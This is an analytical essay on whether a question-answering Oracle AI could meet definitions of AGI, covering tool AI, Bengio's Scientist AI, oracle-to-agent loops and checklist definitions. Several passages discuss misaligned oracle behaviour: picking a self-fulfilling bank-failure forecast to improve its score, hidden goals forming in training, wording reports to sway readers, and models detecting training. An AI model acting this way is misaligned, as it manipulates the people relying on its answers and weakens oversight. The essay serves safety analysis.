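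Yudkowsky also considered adding a rule against side effects, under which any effect on the world other than talking to the programmers would count as infinitely bad. But a working computer moves electrons, which exert tiny gravitational forces on everything nearby, and chaotic systems can amplify small disturbances. The system would score infinitely badly whatever it did, so the rule would give it no guidance. He argued that specifying "answer questions, as the programmers meant them, and do nothing else" is a large part of the problem that the Oracle was supposed to avoid, though he did not claim that an Oracle was impossible.

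The first half of the argument is convincing, because an Oracle looking for a better battery can't simulate every compound and has to pick which ones to try. But choosing which calculations to run is different from choosing between states of the world. A program that looks for the factors of a large number rejects millions of candidates without ranking a world with more computers above a world with fewer. For the search to be dangerous in the way the argument claims, it must also cover actions in the world, such as obtaining more hardware. That seems plausible if developers reward a system for getting answers by any available means and let it gather its own data, but much less plausible if its data and computing power are fixed.

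A forecaster who requires AGI to be "goal-directed" has to define the term. Any Oracle that answers hard questions meets this requirement if the term includes selecting useful calculations, but an Oracle might not meet it if the term means preferring some states of the world to others.

### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that Yudkowsky's institute had neglected a simpler possibility. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his main example, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. He saw no "utility" that the software seeks to maximise. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

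*Tools versus agents* quotes his general definitions. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it to the user, along with the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would also score well. Suppose someone asks for a way to prevent human suffering, and the calculation produces one plan to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A tool would display both plans, and its user could reject the first.

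Karnofsky distinguished tools from Oracles because he thought that people discussing Oracles usually had in mind a dangerous agent trapped in a box. His tool has no drive that would need containing. However, under his definition, tools and agents both rank actions by their effects on the world, and differ only in that a tool reports the result while an agent carries it out. If the calculation counted the report itself as an action, a tool might choose the report's wording for its effect on the reader. Karnofsky's safeguard therefore depends on which actions the calculation covers as well as on who carries out the result.

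According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Karnofsky also believed that a tool-AGI was possible and "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Yudkowsky replied that building a tool AI is not trivial and that it isn't obvious AGI will take that form. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued that AIs limited to computation in support of humans would be less intelligent and less efficient than agents. If he is right, an agent may be the first system to outperform human experts in every subject, and it would count as AGI whether or not the definition excludes Oracles. The gap between 2032 and 2038 in the opening case arises only if a tool like the one Karnofsky described comes first.

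### Prediction without preferences

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people expect a superintelligence to have goals because researchers have typically modelled it as a rational agent that maximises utility. That model began as an idealisation of human decision-makers, and it need not fit a machine trained only to predict. A historian can explain why Napoleon invaded Russia without wanting to invade it, and a predictor could likewise model an agent's plans without having plans of its own.

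An agent selects its outputs for their effects, so it has reason to produce a different output if people intend to respond differently. A pure predictor selects its outputs for accuracy, so people's intentions matter only if they affect whether the answer is true.

Suppose an Oracle AI publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 99% chance of failing. Both forecasts are correct once published. When a forecast of *p* is correct in this sense, its expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. The 5% forecast scores 0.0475 and the 99% forecast scores 0.0099. A system that chose forecasts by their expected score would publish 99%, because the outcome is then easier to predict, and the bank would almost certainly fail.

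Whether a predictor behaves like this depends on details that the word "oracle" leaves open. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes several. A factual oracle predicts what will happen in the real world, while a counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen in an imagined one, usually one that its prediction cannot influence. A counterfactual oracle would estimate how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the forecast. That removes the incentive to cause a panic, but the forecast may be wrong once people have read it. An oracle can also be myopic, meaning it ignores how a prediction might affect later ones.

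### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, leads the best-funded attempt to build a system without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the design "Scientist AI" and note its similarity to earlier oracles. Scientist AI has a world model that generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine that uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

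Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that rests on three pillars. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions available to a system, and a very intelligent person with complete paralysis has none. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has this preference because it favours winning over losing. A program trained to report how likely a photograph is to show a cat doesn't, although it would acquire one if its developers arbitrarily gave cats twice the weight of dogs. They think dangerous agency needs all three pillars. Their Scientist AI has intelligence but no goals, and its only affordance is stating probabilities.

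#### How the design works

The probabilities come from Bayesian statistics. The system weights each theory by how well it fits the data and by how short it is, with each extra bit of length halving the weight. If two theories fit equally well but one takes ten more bits to write down, it gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. To answer a question, the system averages the predictions of all the theories:

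P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

If two theories have equal weight, and one gives a new drug an 80% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none, the system should answer 40%. An ordinary neural network might settle on either theory and be confidently wrong. Averaging also gives each question exactly one correct answer, so the system cannot choose an answer for the effects it would have. Developers can only approximate this average, because nobody can list every theory.

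In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the argument for the component that assigns the probabilities, which they call the Predictor. They add two requirements for keeping goals out of it.

The first, contextualisation, changes the training data. A system that learns to imitate human writing may also imitate the goals and deceptions in it. Developers would therefore convert a sentence such as "AI will never surpass humans" into a record that a certain person wrote it on a certain date. The Predictor then has to estimate separately whether the claim is true, since its truth is one possible explanation of why the person wrote it.

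The other requirement, consequence invariance, is that developers may not reward or select a Predictor for anything that happens after people receive its answers. They would train it on a fixed set of data and could add later observations only to the data for a new training run. Even choosing the version that had been most accurate in use would break the rule, because its answers might have made the world easier to predict. The requirement would rule out the training process that could favour the alarming bank forecast. When several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, code outside the Predictor picks one by criteria that people can inspect.

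Bengio and colleagues want to train an oracle so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. They contrast this with earlier work on oracles, which was mostly about how to contain a superintelligence that already existed.

#### Objections and replies

Critics can object that goals might arise by accident. Training could produce a network with a hidden process that pursues an aim, even though nobody rewarded it for doing so. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a Predictor could cause a major disaster only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that very few possible Predictors would make exactly those errors. They prove a bound on the risk:

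P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of possible Predictors that are dangerous at any one level of performance on the training objective, before training has favoured any of them. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

Those figures are illustrative, because the 2026 paper contains no measured values for a real system. The inequality follows almost directly from how Bengio and colleagues define the two quantities, so the case for safety depends on their informal reasons for expecting both to be small. The argument about *C* is weaker. There is no direct reason for training to favour dangerous Predictors, but it might favour traits that correlate with danger. For example, skill at planning could help a network predict what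 planners will do, and could also help it pursue a hidden aim more effectively. Bengio and colleagues accept that such accidental correlations are possible but assume they are limited.

Another objection is that a network's answers may not reflect what it has learned internally. Bengio and colleagues reply that a further component, the Explainer, generates reasons in ordinary language. The Predictor assigns a probability to each reason and uses those probabilities to produce the answer, so an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should make the system less accurate. They concede that this doesn't cover beliefs the network cannot put into words.

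Contradictory questions cause a subtler problem. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. If B is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective. A hidden process could then choose answers that influence people, so the 2025 plan includes checks for inconsistent questions.

These replies don't address how people use an honest Predictor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that someone could turn one into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

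#### Progress in 2026

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. The July 2026 paper states what contextualisation must achieve but doesn't supply a finished algorithm for it. LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models, which could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. The results are relevant to whether a model might detect that it is in training, but the experiments didn't test the new design.

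LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article from November 2026. Until then, forecasters have no performance record against which to check Gwern's doubt that a system built this way can match an agent of similar size.

Scientist AI's first job will be to monitor other AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Be Giant describes a guardrail that estimates the probability that another system's action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. This guardrail is the risk estimator from the table. Its developers designed it to answer questions, it outputs only probabilities, and it is supposed to have no goals, yet its answers will block other systems' actions without a person reading them first. If an Oracle is defined by what its operators permit, Scientist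 AI will stop being one when it starts this job, even though nothing inside it will have changed.

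## Can a system that only answers questions meet a definition of AGI?

An Oracle AI's answers could direct a whole project, not just block another system's actions, if someone keeps asking it what to do next and follows its answers. Whether the Oracle then meets a definition of AGI depends on how well this works and on whether the result counts as the Oracle's under that definition.

### Turning a task into a series of questions

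Suppose a company wants a cheaper battery. It has an Oracle, a laboratory and an employee who follows instructions.

1. The employee writes down everything that has happened so far.
2. The employee shows the Oracle this record, states the goal and asks for the best next action.
3. The employee carries out the action, for example by ordering a chemical or testing a cell.
4. The employee adds the action and its result to the record, then returns to step 2.

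The loop ends when the Oracle answers that the company has reached its goal or should give up. In symbols:

aₜ = O(q(hₜ))

Here *t* is the step number, and hₜ is the history of every action and result before that step. The function *q* turns the history into a question that includes the goal. The Oracle, *O*, answers that question, and its answer, aₜ, is the action to take at step *t*. If the action has the result rₜ, the next history is hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, rₜ).

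If the Oracle answers all these questions well, a person can turn any cognitive task into a series of questions for it. For example, writing software and negotiating a lease by email are both sequences of choices, and the person can ask the Oracle what to do at each one.

The question includes the goal, so the Oracle doesn't need one of its own. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about a language model trained only to imitate human text. If the user states a goal in the input at every turn, the output is a sample of what a person with that goal would probably have written. They add that feeding new observations back to the system could also make it aware of its own situation.

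It matters that the employee asks again after every action. *Tools versus agents* argues that a question-answerer suits jobs like planning a route, while an agent is much more useful for complex plans that involve research and experiments. This is a good objection to asking for the whole plan at once. If the battery project needs ten experiments with two possible outcomes each, a complete plan has to cover 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of results, whereas an employee who asks again after each experiment needs to ask only ten questions.

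"What is the best next action?" is still a hard question. An Oracle could answer chemistry questions better than anyone but be bad at judging when to abandon a line of research. An Oracle that outputs only probabilities, like Scientist AI, couldn't propose an action, so an employee using it would have to list candidates and ask how likely each one is to lead to success. That likelihood depends on what the employee does later, which depends on the Oracle's later answers, so the Oracle would partly be predicting its own answers. The employee could avoid this by asking what an excellent project manager would do next, but the results probably wouldn't be much better than an excellent manager's.

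*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) proves a formal version of the reduction. Wang's plain oracle has no memory, and the probability of each response to a given question never changes. If someone builds an agent on top of such an oracle and publishes a full description of how it works, a program that only queries the plain oracle can reproduce the agent's effects on its environment with the same chance of success. Wang acknowledges that requiring a full description is a strong condition, because commercial agents often rely on private tools and data. An Oracle's inability to act is therefore no barrier in principle, but someone still has to write the program that queries it.

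If that program is a few lines long and works for any task, the general ability comes from the Oracle. But Wang notes that the program may need control code for each task, which skilled engineers have to write and debug. In that case, the general ability comes partly from the engineers.

### What the loop costs

An Oracle that takes two seconds to answer could run an advertising campaign, but it couldn't steer a car, which travels 60 metres in that time on a motorway. The delay is longer if an employee has to carry out each answer. At two minutes per step, a project of 1,000 steps takes 33 hours, while a program that needs one second per step takes 17 minutes. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes an oracle that interacts with a lasting world as an agent whose actions are text. It has less control than other agents and can do less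 in a given time. On this view, the difference between an Oracle and an agent is a matter of degree.

The Oracle also retains nothing between questions, so the employee has to send the whole history every time. Wang measures this extra reading in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. Suppose each of 100 steps adds 500 tokens to the history. The Oracle has to read 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,525,000 tokens, while an agent that remembers what it has read needs to read only 50,000. The gap is smaller if remembering also uses resources. If each reuse of an old token counts as a tenth of reading a new one, the agent's total rises to the equivalent of 297,500 tokens, and the Oracle's total is about 8 times as large instead of 50.

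The employee could save money by sending a summary. Wang's proof uses a task in which the right action depends on every detail of the history, so the Oracle has to guess if the summary omits anything. Few real tasks depend on every detail, but a supplier's remark in the first week of a project might explain a fault in the thirtieth, and nobody writing the summary would have known to include it.

People also get better at a job by doing it. This Oracle's abilities are fixed when its training ends, and whatever it learns during a project exists only in the record. The record works for facts, such as a customer's preferences, but probably less well for skills that take practice. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, beyond what fits in a model's input, as a large open problem for current methods, so most agents would share this weakness.

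Physical work is harder for the loop than office work. The Oracle can explain how to solder a joint, but a person has to do the soldering. For a robot to do it instead, a program would have to turn camera images into questions many times a second and turn the answers into movements. An Oracle that takes two seconds to answer is far too slow for that. Other physical delays, such as the time a chemical reaction takes, would be the same for an agent.

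Finally, it matters who carries out the answers. A skilled chemist might quietly correct a bad instruction, and the project would then succeed partly because of the chemist. The definition of high-level machine intelligence in surveys of AI researchers requires "unaided" machines, so a loop in which a person carries out the answers wouldn't qualify, although the same loop with a program in the person's place might.

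### Errors over a hundred steps

Suppose the Oracle's answers are right 98% of the time, and a task has 100 steps, where a wrong action at any step makes the whole task fail. The chance of success is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, even though the same Oracle would get top marks in any exam. For a 90% chance of success, its answers would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

Wang uses the term "goal loss" for an action that puts the goal permanently out of reach. The chance of success can't exceed the product of the chances of avoiding goal loss at each step. If a task has no end, such as keeping a company solvent, any fixed risk per step makes eventual failure certain. To have a lasting chance of success, the system has to reduce the risk fast enough that the risks of all future steps add up to a finite total.

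Most real errors aren't fatal. A wrong answer from a plain oracle usually costs only another question, as Wang points out, and the danger comes from acting on it. Let *p* be the chance that an answer moves the task forward and *f* the chance that it leads to a fatal action. Any other answer does no harm, and the employee just asks again. If the attempts are independent, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability

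(p / (p + f))ⁿ

With *p* at 98%, checking the answers before anyone acts on them has a large effect over 100 steps:

| Errors caught before anyone acts | Chance of a fatal action per answer | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 13% |
| Half | 1% | 36% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 82% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 98% |

Undoing errors works as well as catching them. If the employee can reverse nine wrong actions out of ten, the chance of success is again 82%. False alarms make little difference. If a check catches 90% of errors but also rejects a tenth of the correct answers, the chance of finishing is still 80%, though the employee has to ask about 113 questions instead of 100.

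These figures assume that the Oracle's errors are independent, which is often untrue. If the Oracle has a mistaken belief about a chemical, it will probably repeat the mistake when the employee asks again, and approve it when asked to check. If half of its errors are like this, asking the Oracle to check its own work can't raise the chance of success above 36%. The employee needs a different source of evidence, such as a laboratory test. Such evidence is easy to get in programming, where a developer can run the code, and much scarcer in diplomacy, where a diplomat can't take back a message.

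The same arithmetic applies to agents, so an agent that chooses the right action 98% of the time also has a 13% chance of finishing the task. If anything, the Oracle has a small advantage, because people can check each written answer before acting on it. Unreliability may be a good reason to deny that a system is AGI, but that reason applies equally to agents.

### One Oracle under ten definitions

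We can compare the definitions by applying them to a hypothetical Oracle that accepts text, images and sound and replies in text. It answers questions in every subject truthfully and better than any human expert. It retains nothing between questions, and its makers have not published its training data.

The table gives two results for each definition. Under "Answers only", the Oracle is connected only to a screen. Under "In a loop", a simple program asks the Oracle questions, carries out its answers through ordinary software or a robot, and catches enough errors for long tasks to succeed.

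Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, counted AGI as arriving when someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who has access to experts. A draft Manifold market on the exact year of AGI uses the term "drop-in remote worker" for an AI that it would commonly make sense to use instead of hiring a person. The market's creator also requires a long Turing test but leaves out robotics.

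| Definition | Answers only | In a loop | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, Anthony | Fail | Unclear | Playing *Montezuma's Revenge*; in a loop, fewer than ten SAT exams in training |
| General AI, Barnett | Fail | Unclear | Assembling the model car |
| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test, Barnett | Fail | Pass | Pretending to be human |
| Turing test against a top-5% human, Samotsvety | Fail | Pass | Pretending to be human |
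| Drop-in remote worker, Manifold | Fail | Unclear | Doing the job unprompted; in a loop, speed and cost |
| High-level machine intelligence, expert surveys | Fail | Unclear | "Unaided"; in a loop, physical tasks and cost |
| LessWrong post, November 2020 | Unclear | Pass | Whether a cognitive "task" includes carrying it out |
| Charter, OpenAI | Fail | Unclear | "Highly autonomous"; in a loop, how much valuable work is physical |
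| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | Pass | Pass | "Most" non-physical tasks, with autonomy on a separate scale |
| AGI score, Hendrycks and colleagues | Fail | Fail | Forming long-term memories |

Adding the loop changes eight of the ten results, although the Oracle is the same. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a definition applies to a model alone or to a model with software around it. The creator of the remote-worker market was inclined not to count a system that could in principle qualify but that nobody had packaged to meet the criteria. Under that rule, the Oracle would count as AGI only once somebody wrote the software around it.

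Barnett's question allows more equipment. In the wording that Manifold preserves, the system must assemble the car "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so the examiners may attach robot arms. The result then depends on whether the Oracle can control the arms quickly and precisely enough, and on how the examiners interpret "autonomously", which appears in the same condition.

Whether an Oracle passes the Turing tests depends on which question it receives. If a judge asks whether it is human, it truthfully answers no and fails. A program between the judge and the Oracle could instead ask the Oracle, "What would a person type next in this conversation?", and send the answer to the judge after a suitable delay. The Oracle's answer is still truthful, and the deception comes from the person who wrote the program. Samotsvety's version also helps the Oracle by letting the human contestant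 consult experts, so a judge can't identify the machine just because it knows a great deal.

The Oracle's pass under "Competent AGI" is the most useful result for anyone in favor of counting Oracles as AGI. Genewein and colleagues adopt this level as their definition of AGI, and they think high cognitive ability can theoretically be separated from agency. The pass could be disputed because the tasks include learning new skills. An assessor who thought that learning had to last could reasonably fail the Oracle, though the word "most" in the definition allows some failures.

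By contrast, the loop doesn't help the Oracle meet the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues. They consider resending the history a "compensatory strategy", so it earns the Oracle no points for long-term memory.

### When a checklist gives the wrong result

The imagined Oracle fails both Metaculus checklists when it only answers questions. It could help cure diseases and still not count, because it can't play a video game, assemble a model car or pretend to be human. Few people care about these tasks except as signs of general ability, but they can still determine a forecast. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet 500 units of play money on "no" because of the requirements for *Montezuma's Revenge* and a unified system. The bet was sensible under the rules, but it provides very little evidence about when machines will be able to do most cognitive work.

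A system can fail a test that requires it to seem human because it honestly admits to being a machine. A trader raised this objection on Manifold's remote-worker market, and the creator suggested that the human contestants could pretend to be machines. All the contestants would then say they were artificial, and the judges would have to look for abilities that the real machine lacked. The creator would also reject a result if the judges had spotted the machine because it was too clever or too fast. The trader replied that nobody would run such an elaborate test and proposed dropping the Turing test altogether. The trader is probably right that it is impractical, since even the ordinary long version needs a panel of experts for two hours.

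A system that isn't general can also pass a checklist, because developers can train it on the listed tasks and little else. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a tiny play-money market about this problem. Its creator worried that "a rigid model", unable to develop new capabilities for itself, might satisfy Barnett's conditions. The market will resolve "yes" if the creator finds it absurd to call the system that meets them AGI, and traders put the chance of that at 76%. The creator's rough test is whether a fundamental limitation prevents the system from doing things like running a company or developing a medicine, or whether it merely lacks computing power and other resources. By this test, the Oracle in a loop does better than a system trained mainly on the listed tasks.

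A forecasting question can resolve before general AI exists if developers train systems for the tasks on its list. It can also stay open long after many people would say that AGI has arrived, if the most capable system is an Oracle that nobody has connected to a game controller. Both errors can affect the same question, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### The dispute over "unified"

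The requirement for a "unified" system is meant to stop a system that isn't general from passing. In January 2026, Colbourn and a commenter called fergusq argued on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, about whether it does. Colbourn's *AI Risk timelines* (2026) had used forecasts of AGI to argue that there was a 10% chance of it arriving that year. Fergusq replied that the Metaculus questions don't forecast AGI, because most of their tasks are narrow and a system could perform them without being good at anything else.

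Colbourn answered that a single unified system has to do all four tasks, and that it must not have been trained only for them. Such a system would have to be general enough for many other tasks. But fergusq pointed out that the wording contains no such rule about training. It excludes a system "cobbled together" from specialised parts, and a neural network trained on four separate tasks has no separate parts, because it uses the same internal settings for all of them.

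For example, fergusq imagined training OpenAI's GPT-5 further on SAT mathematics, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would be one network that could explain its reasoning or report on its progress in the game, as the clause requires. The extra training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks. The 100-hour limit on the game wouldn't do much to exclude such a system either, because developers could first train it on very similar games and then give it less than 100 hours on the real one.

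Colbourn pointed to the end of the clause, which calls for "a single system applicable to many problems". The next day Colbourn conceded the point but said that nobody seemed to be building such a system, even though it already looked possible.

The literal wording favors fergusq's case. "Many problems" might mean more than the four on the list, but the clause doesn't specify how many more or who should test them. The GPT-5 example is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5 was a broad model before the extra training and would probably still be able to do a lot afterwards. A better example would be a new network trained only on the four tasks. That network would also need to pass the Turing test. fergusq left that test out of the example and accepted that it was not a narrow task. Judges can bring up any subject, so a network with no knowledge beyond the list should fail. In practice, a demanding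 Turing test does more than the "unified" clause to exclude narrow systems, but fergusq doubted that anyone would run the test well enough.

If some forecasters read the clause as Colbourn first did and others read it as fergusq did, the median of their dates doesn't clearly refer to either event. Another example in the same thread is a Metaculus question that requires an AI that can build a programming system that can write, "from scratch", a system for transcribing speech. Some commenters thought existing models already qualified, because a model can write a short program that trains a standard network on public recordings. Others seem to have assumed that the AI had to invent a new design, which the question's background text implies but the condition itself doesn't require.

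### An Oracle compared with a specialist

Genewein and colleagues do not count specialist systems as superintelligence because each is superhuman in only one subject. Their two examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go.

A specialised system can pass a checklist if the list is short enough or falls within its subject. The creator of the remote-worker market on Manifold recalls that people once presumed a machine would need AGI to play chess like a grandmaster. A forecasting question based on that belief would have resolved "yes" for a program that could only play chess. A machine that answered every mathematics question perfectly but knew nothing else would meet the SAT condition in Anthony's question. It would fail the Turing test once a judge asked about another subject. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it full marks for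 mathematics, which is worth only 10 points out of 100, and Morris and colleagues would classify it as a superhuman narrow system.

The mathematics machine fails in this loop because it has no useful answer when the employee asks for the best next action in the battery project. The employee could translate part of the project into mathematics, for example by writing the delivery schedule as a set of equations, but would have to supply the knowledge of deliveries that the machine lacks. The broad Oracle doesn't need this help, so combining it with a program that turns its answers into actions produces a system that can attempt almost any cognitive task.

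Unlike the Oracle, AlphaGo behaves as an agent within a game, choosing moves over many steps in order to win, but it can't do anything outside Go. If a forecaster requires an AGI to act, AlphaGo meets that requirement and the Oracle doesn't. Yet an engineer could write the program the Oracle lacks in an afternoon, while AlphaGo would need entirely new training before it could suggest a cheaper battery.

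## Should the definition depend on what a system can do or on what it was built for?

People choose a definition of AGI for a purpose, so it can't turn out true or false as a forecast can. A forecaster needs one that picks out an event worth forecasting and that someone can later use to judge whether the event has happened. Capability definitions are usually easier to apply. People who prefer design definitions reply that a test can be easy to apply and still pick out the wrong machine.

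### Reasons to judge a system by what it can do

Morris and colleagues, who proposed the levels of AGI, agree with Alan Turing that whether a machine can think is separate from what it can do. They argue that what it can do is "much more straightforward to measure and more important for evaluating impacts".

Consciousness is a good example of the measurement problem. The philosopher John Searle used the term "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, but scientists have no agreed way to find out whether a machine is conscious. A forecasting question that required consciousness might therefore never resolve. By contrast, an examiner can check an Oracle's diagnosis against a biopsy.

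A correct diagnosis helps the patient whether or not the Oracle understands medicine the way a doctor does. A hospital deciding whether to hire fewer radiologists will look at error rates. Many people who ask when AGI will arrive want to know when effects like these will begin.

A definition that specifies how a system must work can also exclude the machine that eventually gets built. Gubrud's 1997 description of AGI included rivalling the brain in complexity. Morris and colleagues point out that transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, have succeeded without learning as people do. Whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results is an empirical question, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) holds that definitions should not settle empirical questions.

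The makers' intentions are even harder to use than a system's internals. An inspector with access to a model can at least examine it, but its makers may keep their intentions to themselves, disagree with one another or change their minds. Suppose two companies train identical models, but one company wanted an adviser and the other wanted an agent. A definition based on purpose could count only one of the models as AGI. It would also let a company influence whether its model counted as AGI by changing how it publicly described the model's purpose.

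Developers don't know everything their systems can do. Morris and colleagues note that people usually associate AGI with "emergent" abilities, which the developer did not explicitly anticipate. A definition based on the developer's plans would leave these abilities out, even though they are the ones other people are likely to be least prepared for.

Morris and colleagues also want the definition to depend on a system's potential rather than its deployment, because laws or safety concerns can keep a capable machine out of use. Their scale for autonomy runs from no AI, through a "consultant" that works only when someone calls on it, to a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people choose how much to allow. They might build an AGI and decide not to run it autonomously, just as a learner may practise driving manually even when cars can drive themselves. An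 Oracle that works as a consultant could therefore be a very advanced AGI.

Generality is hard to test. Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can list every task a general system should manage, so they propose a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. They expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, since people also fail at some tasks, and they don't give a figure.

### What a test can miss

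Testers see only a sample of what the system would do, however many tasks they add. Suppose they draw 300 tasks at random from a large collection, and the system completes all of them. A system that fails 1% of the time would complete all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but only for tasks like those in the collection.

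An examiner can learn more from knowing how a system works than from testing it alone. Two programs might both multiply whole numbers, one by the method children learn at school and the other by looking up the answer in a table that stops at 1,000 × 1,000. They will get the same score on any test that uses numbers up to 1,000, but an examiner who has read the code knows that only the first can multiply 1,001 by 1,001.

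### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block applied the same idea to conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, provided one person's replies all make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in an hour.

The machine uses the list to talk to a judge:

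1. The judge types a sentence.
2. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The judge replies.
4. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth.

This continues until the hour is up. To give the machine a consistent personality, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

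The machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not just on whether it can behave intelligently.

Block compares the machine to Jones, a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other. Onlookers may think Jones is a genius until they learn his method, and then they change their minds even though they haven't seen him make a bad move.

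This argument doesn't require machines to think as people do. Block says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours. He excludes only processing that is too simple, such as searching a list, and admits he can't say exactly what richer processing would involve.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence *is*.

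That reply works for a philosopher but is much less useful to a forecaster, who cares about machines that people might build. If every buildable machine that can hold an expert conversation for two hours also has rich internal processing, then the conversation is good evidence of the processing. Block also suggests a smaller version, with a basic vocabulary of 850 words and some conversational tricks, which might do as well as an ordinary, easily distracted person. This is a better reason to worry about an easy Turing test than about a demanding one.

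Defenders of capability definitions could add a rule that the system must not need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block thinks this concedes his point, because the rule concerns what happens inside the machine. But a forecaster could require the system to run on existing hardware, which an examiner can check without knowing how the system works. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, rejects his conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

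The lookup table is also a poor model of the Oracle in the opening case. It contains only replies its programmers thought of, so it couldn't tell an engineer how to build a better battery unless the programmers already knew how. An Oracle that answers new questions better than any expert must do more than repeat its programmers' answers.

### Chollet's measure of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) raises a more practical objection to judging systems by test scores, which is that developers can "buy" skill by writing their own knowledge into a program or giving it a vast amount of practice. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It also played only a restricted version of the game,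 with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills is meant to correct for this. In outline, each task contributes this much to a system's score:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Priors* measure how much of the solution the system contained before training. *Experience* measures how much relevant new information it received during training. *Generalisation difficulty* is high when the simplest program that worked in training would need many changes to work in the test. All three are fractions of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. The *value* is how much the assessor cares about the task. The final score is an average over all the tasks the assessor chose.

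Suppose, using invented numbers, that two systems reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both start with priors of 0.1. The faster learner needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.5. The slower one needs experience of 0.8, so it scores 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.5. Both would get the same mark on an ordinary exam, but on Chollet's measure the faster learner is three times as intelligent. A real test has to approximate the formula, because the formula relies on the shortest program for a task and no general method can find it.

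Chollet attributes intelligence only to the system that learns, not to the "skill program" it produces. By this measure, if an Oracle's abilities are fixed when training ends, the training process might be intelligent while the Oracle is only its product, even though the Oracle is what would design batteries and diagnose patients. An Oracle that can learn an invented game from rules in the question is harder to classify, because some of the learning then happens inside the Oracle.

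Chollet doesn't claim that this is the only correct definition. He accepts that performance is the right measure when the only goal is to do a specified task, but objects to using it when people want a system that can handle situations its creators didn't plan for. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, expresses doubt that intelligence is only efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it.

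Chollet's measure takes a system's history into account, but it is still close to a capability definition, because the ability to learn is a capability that an examiner can test, for example by limiting a system to 100 hours on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### An algorithm and its approximations

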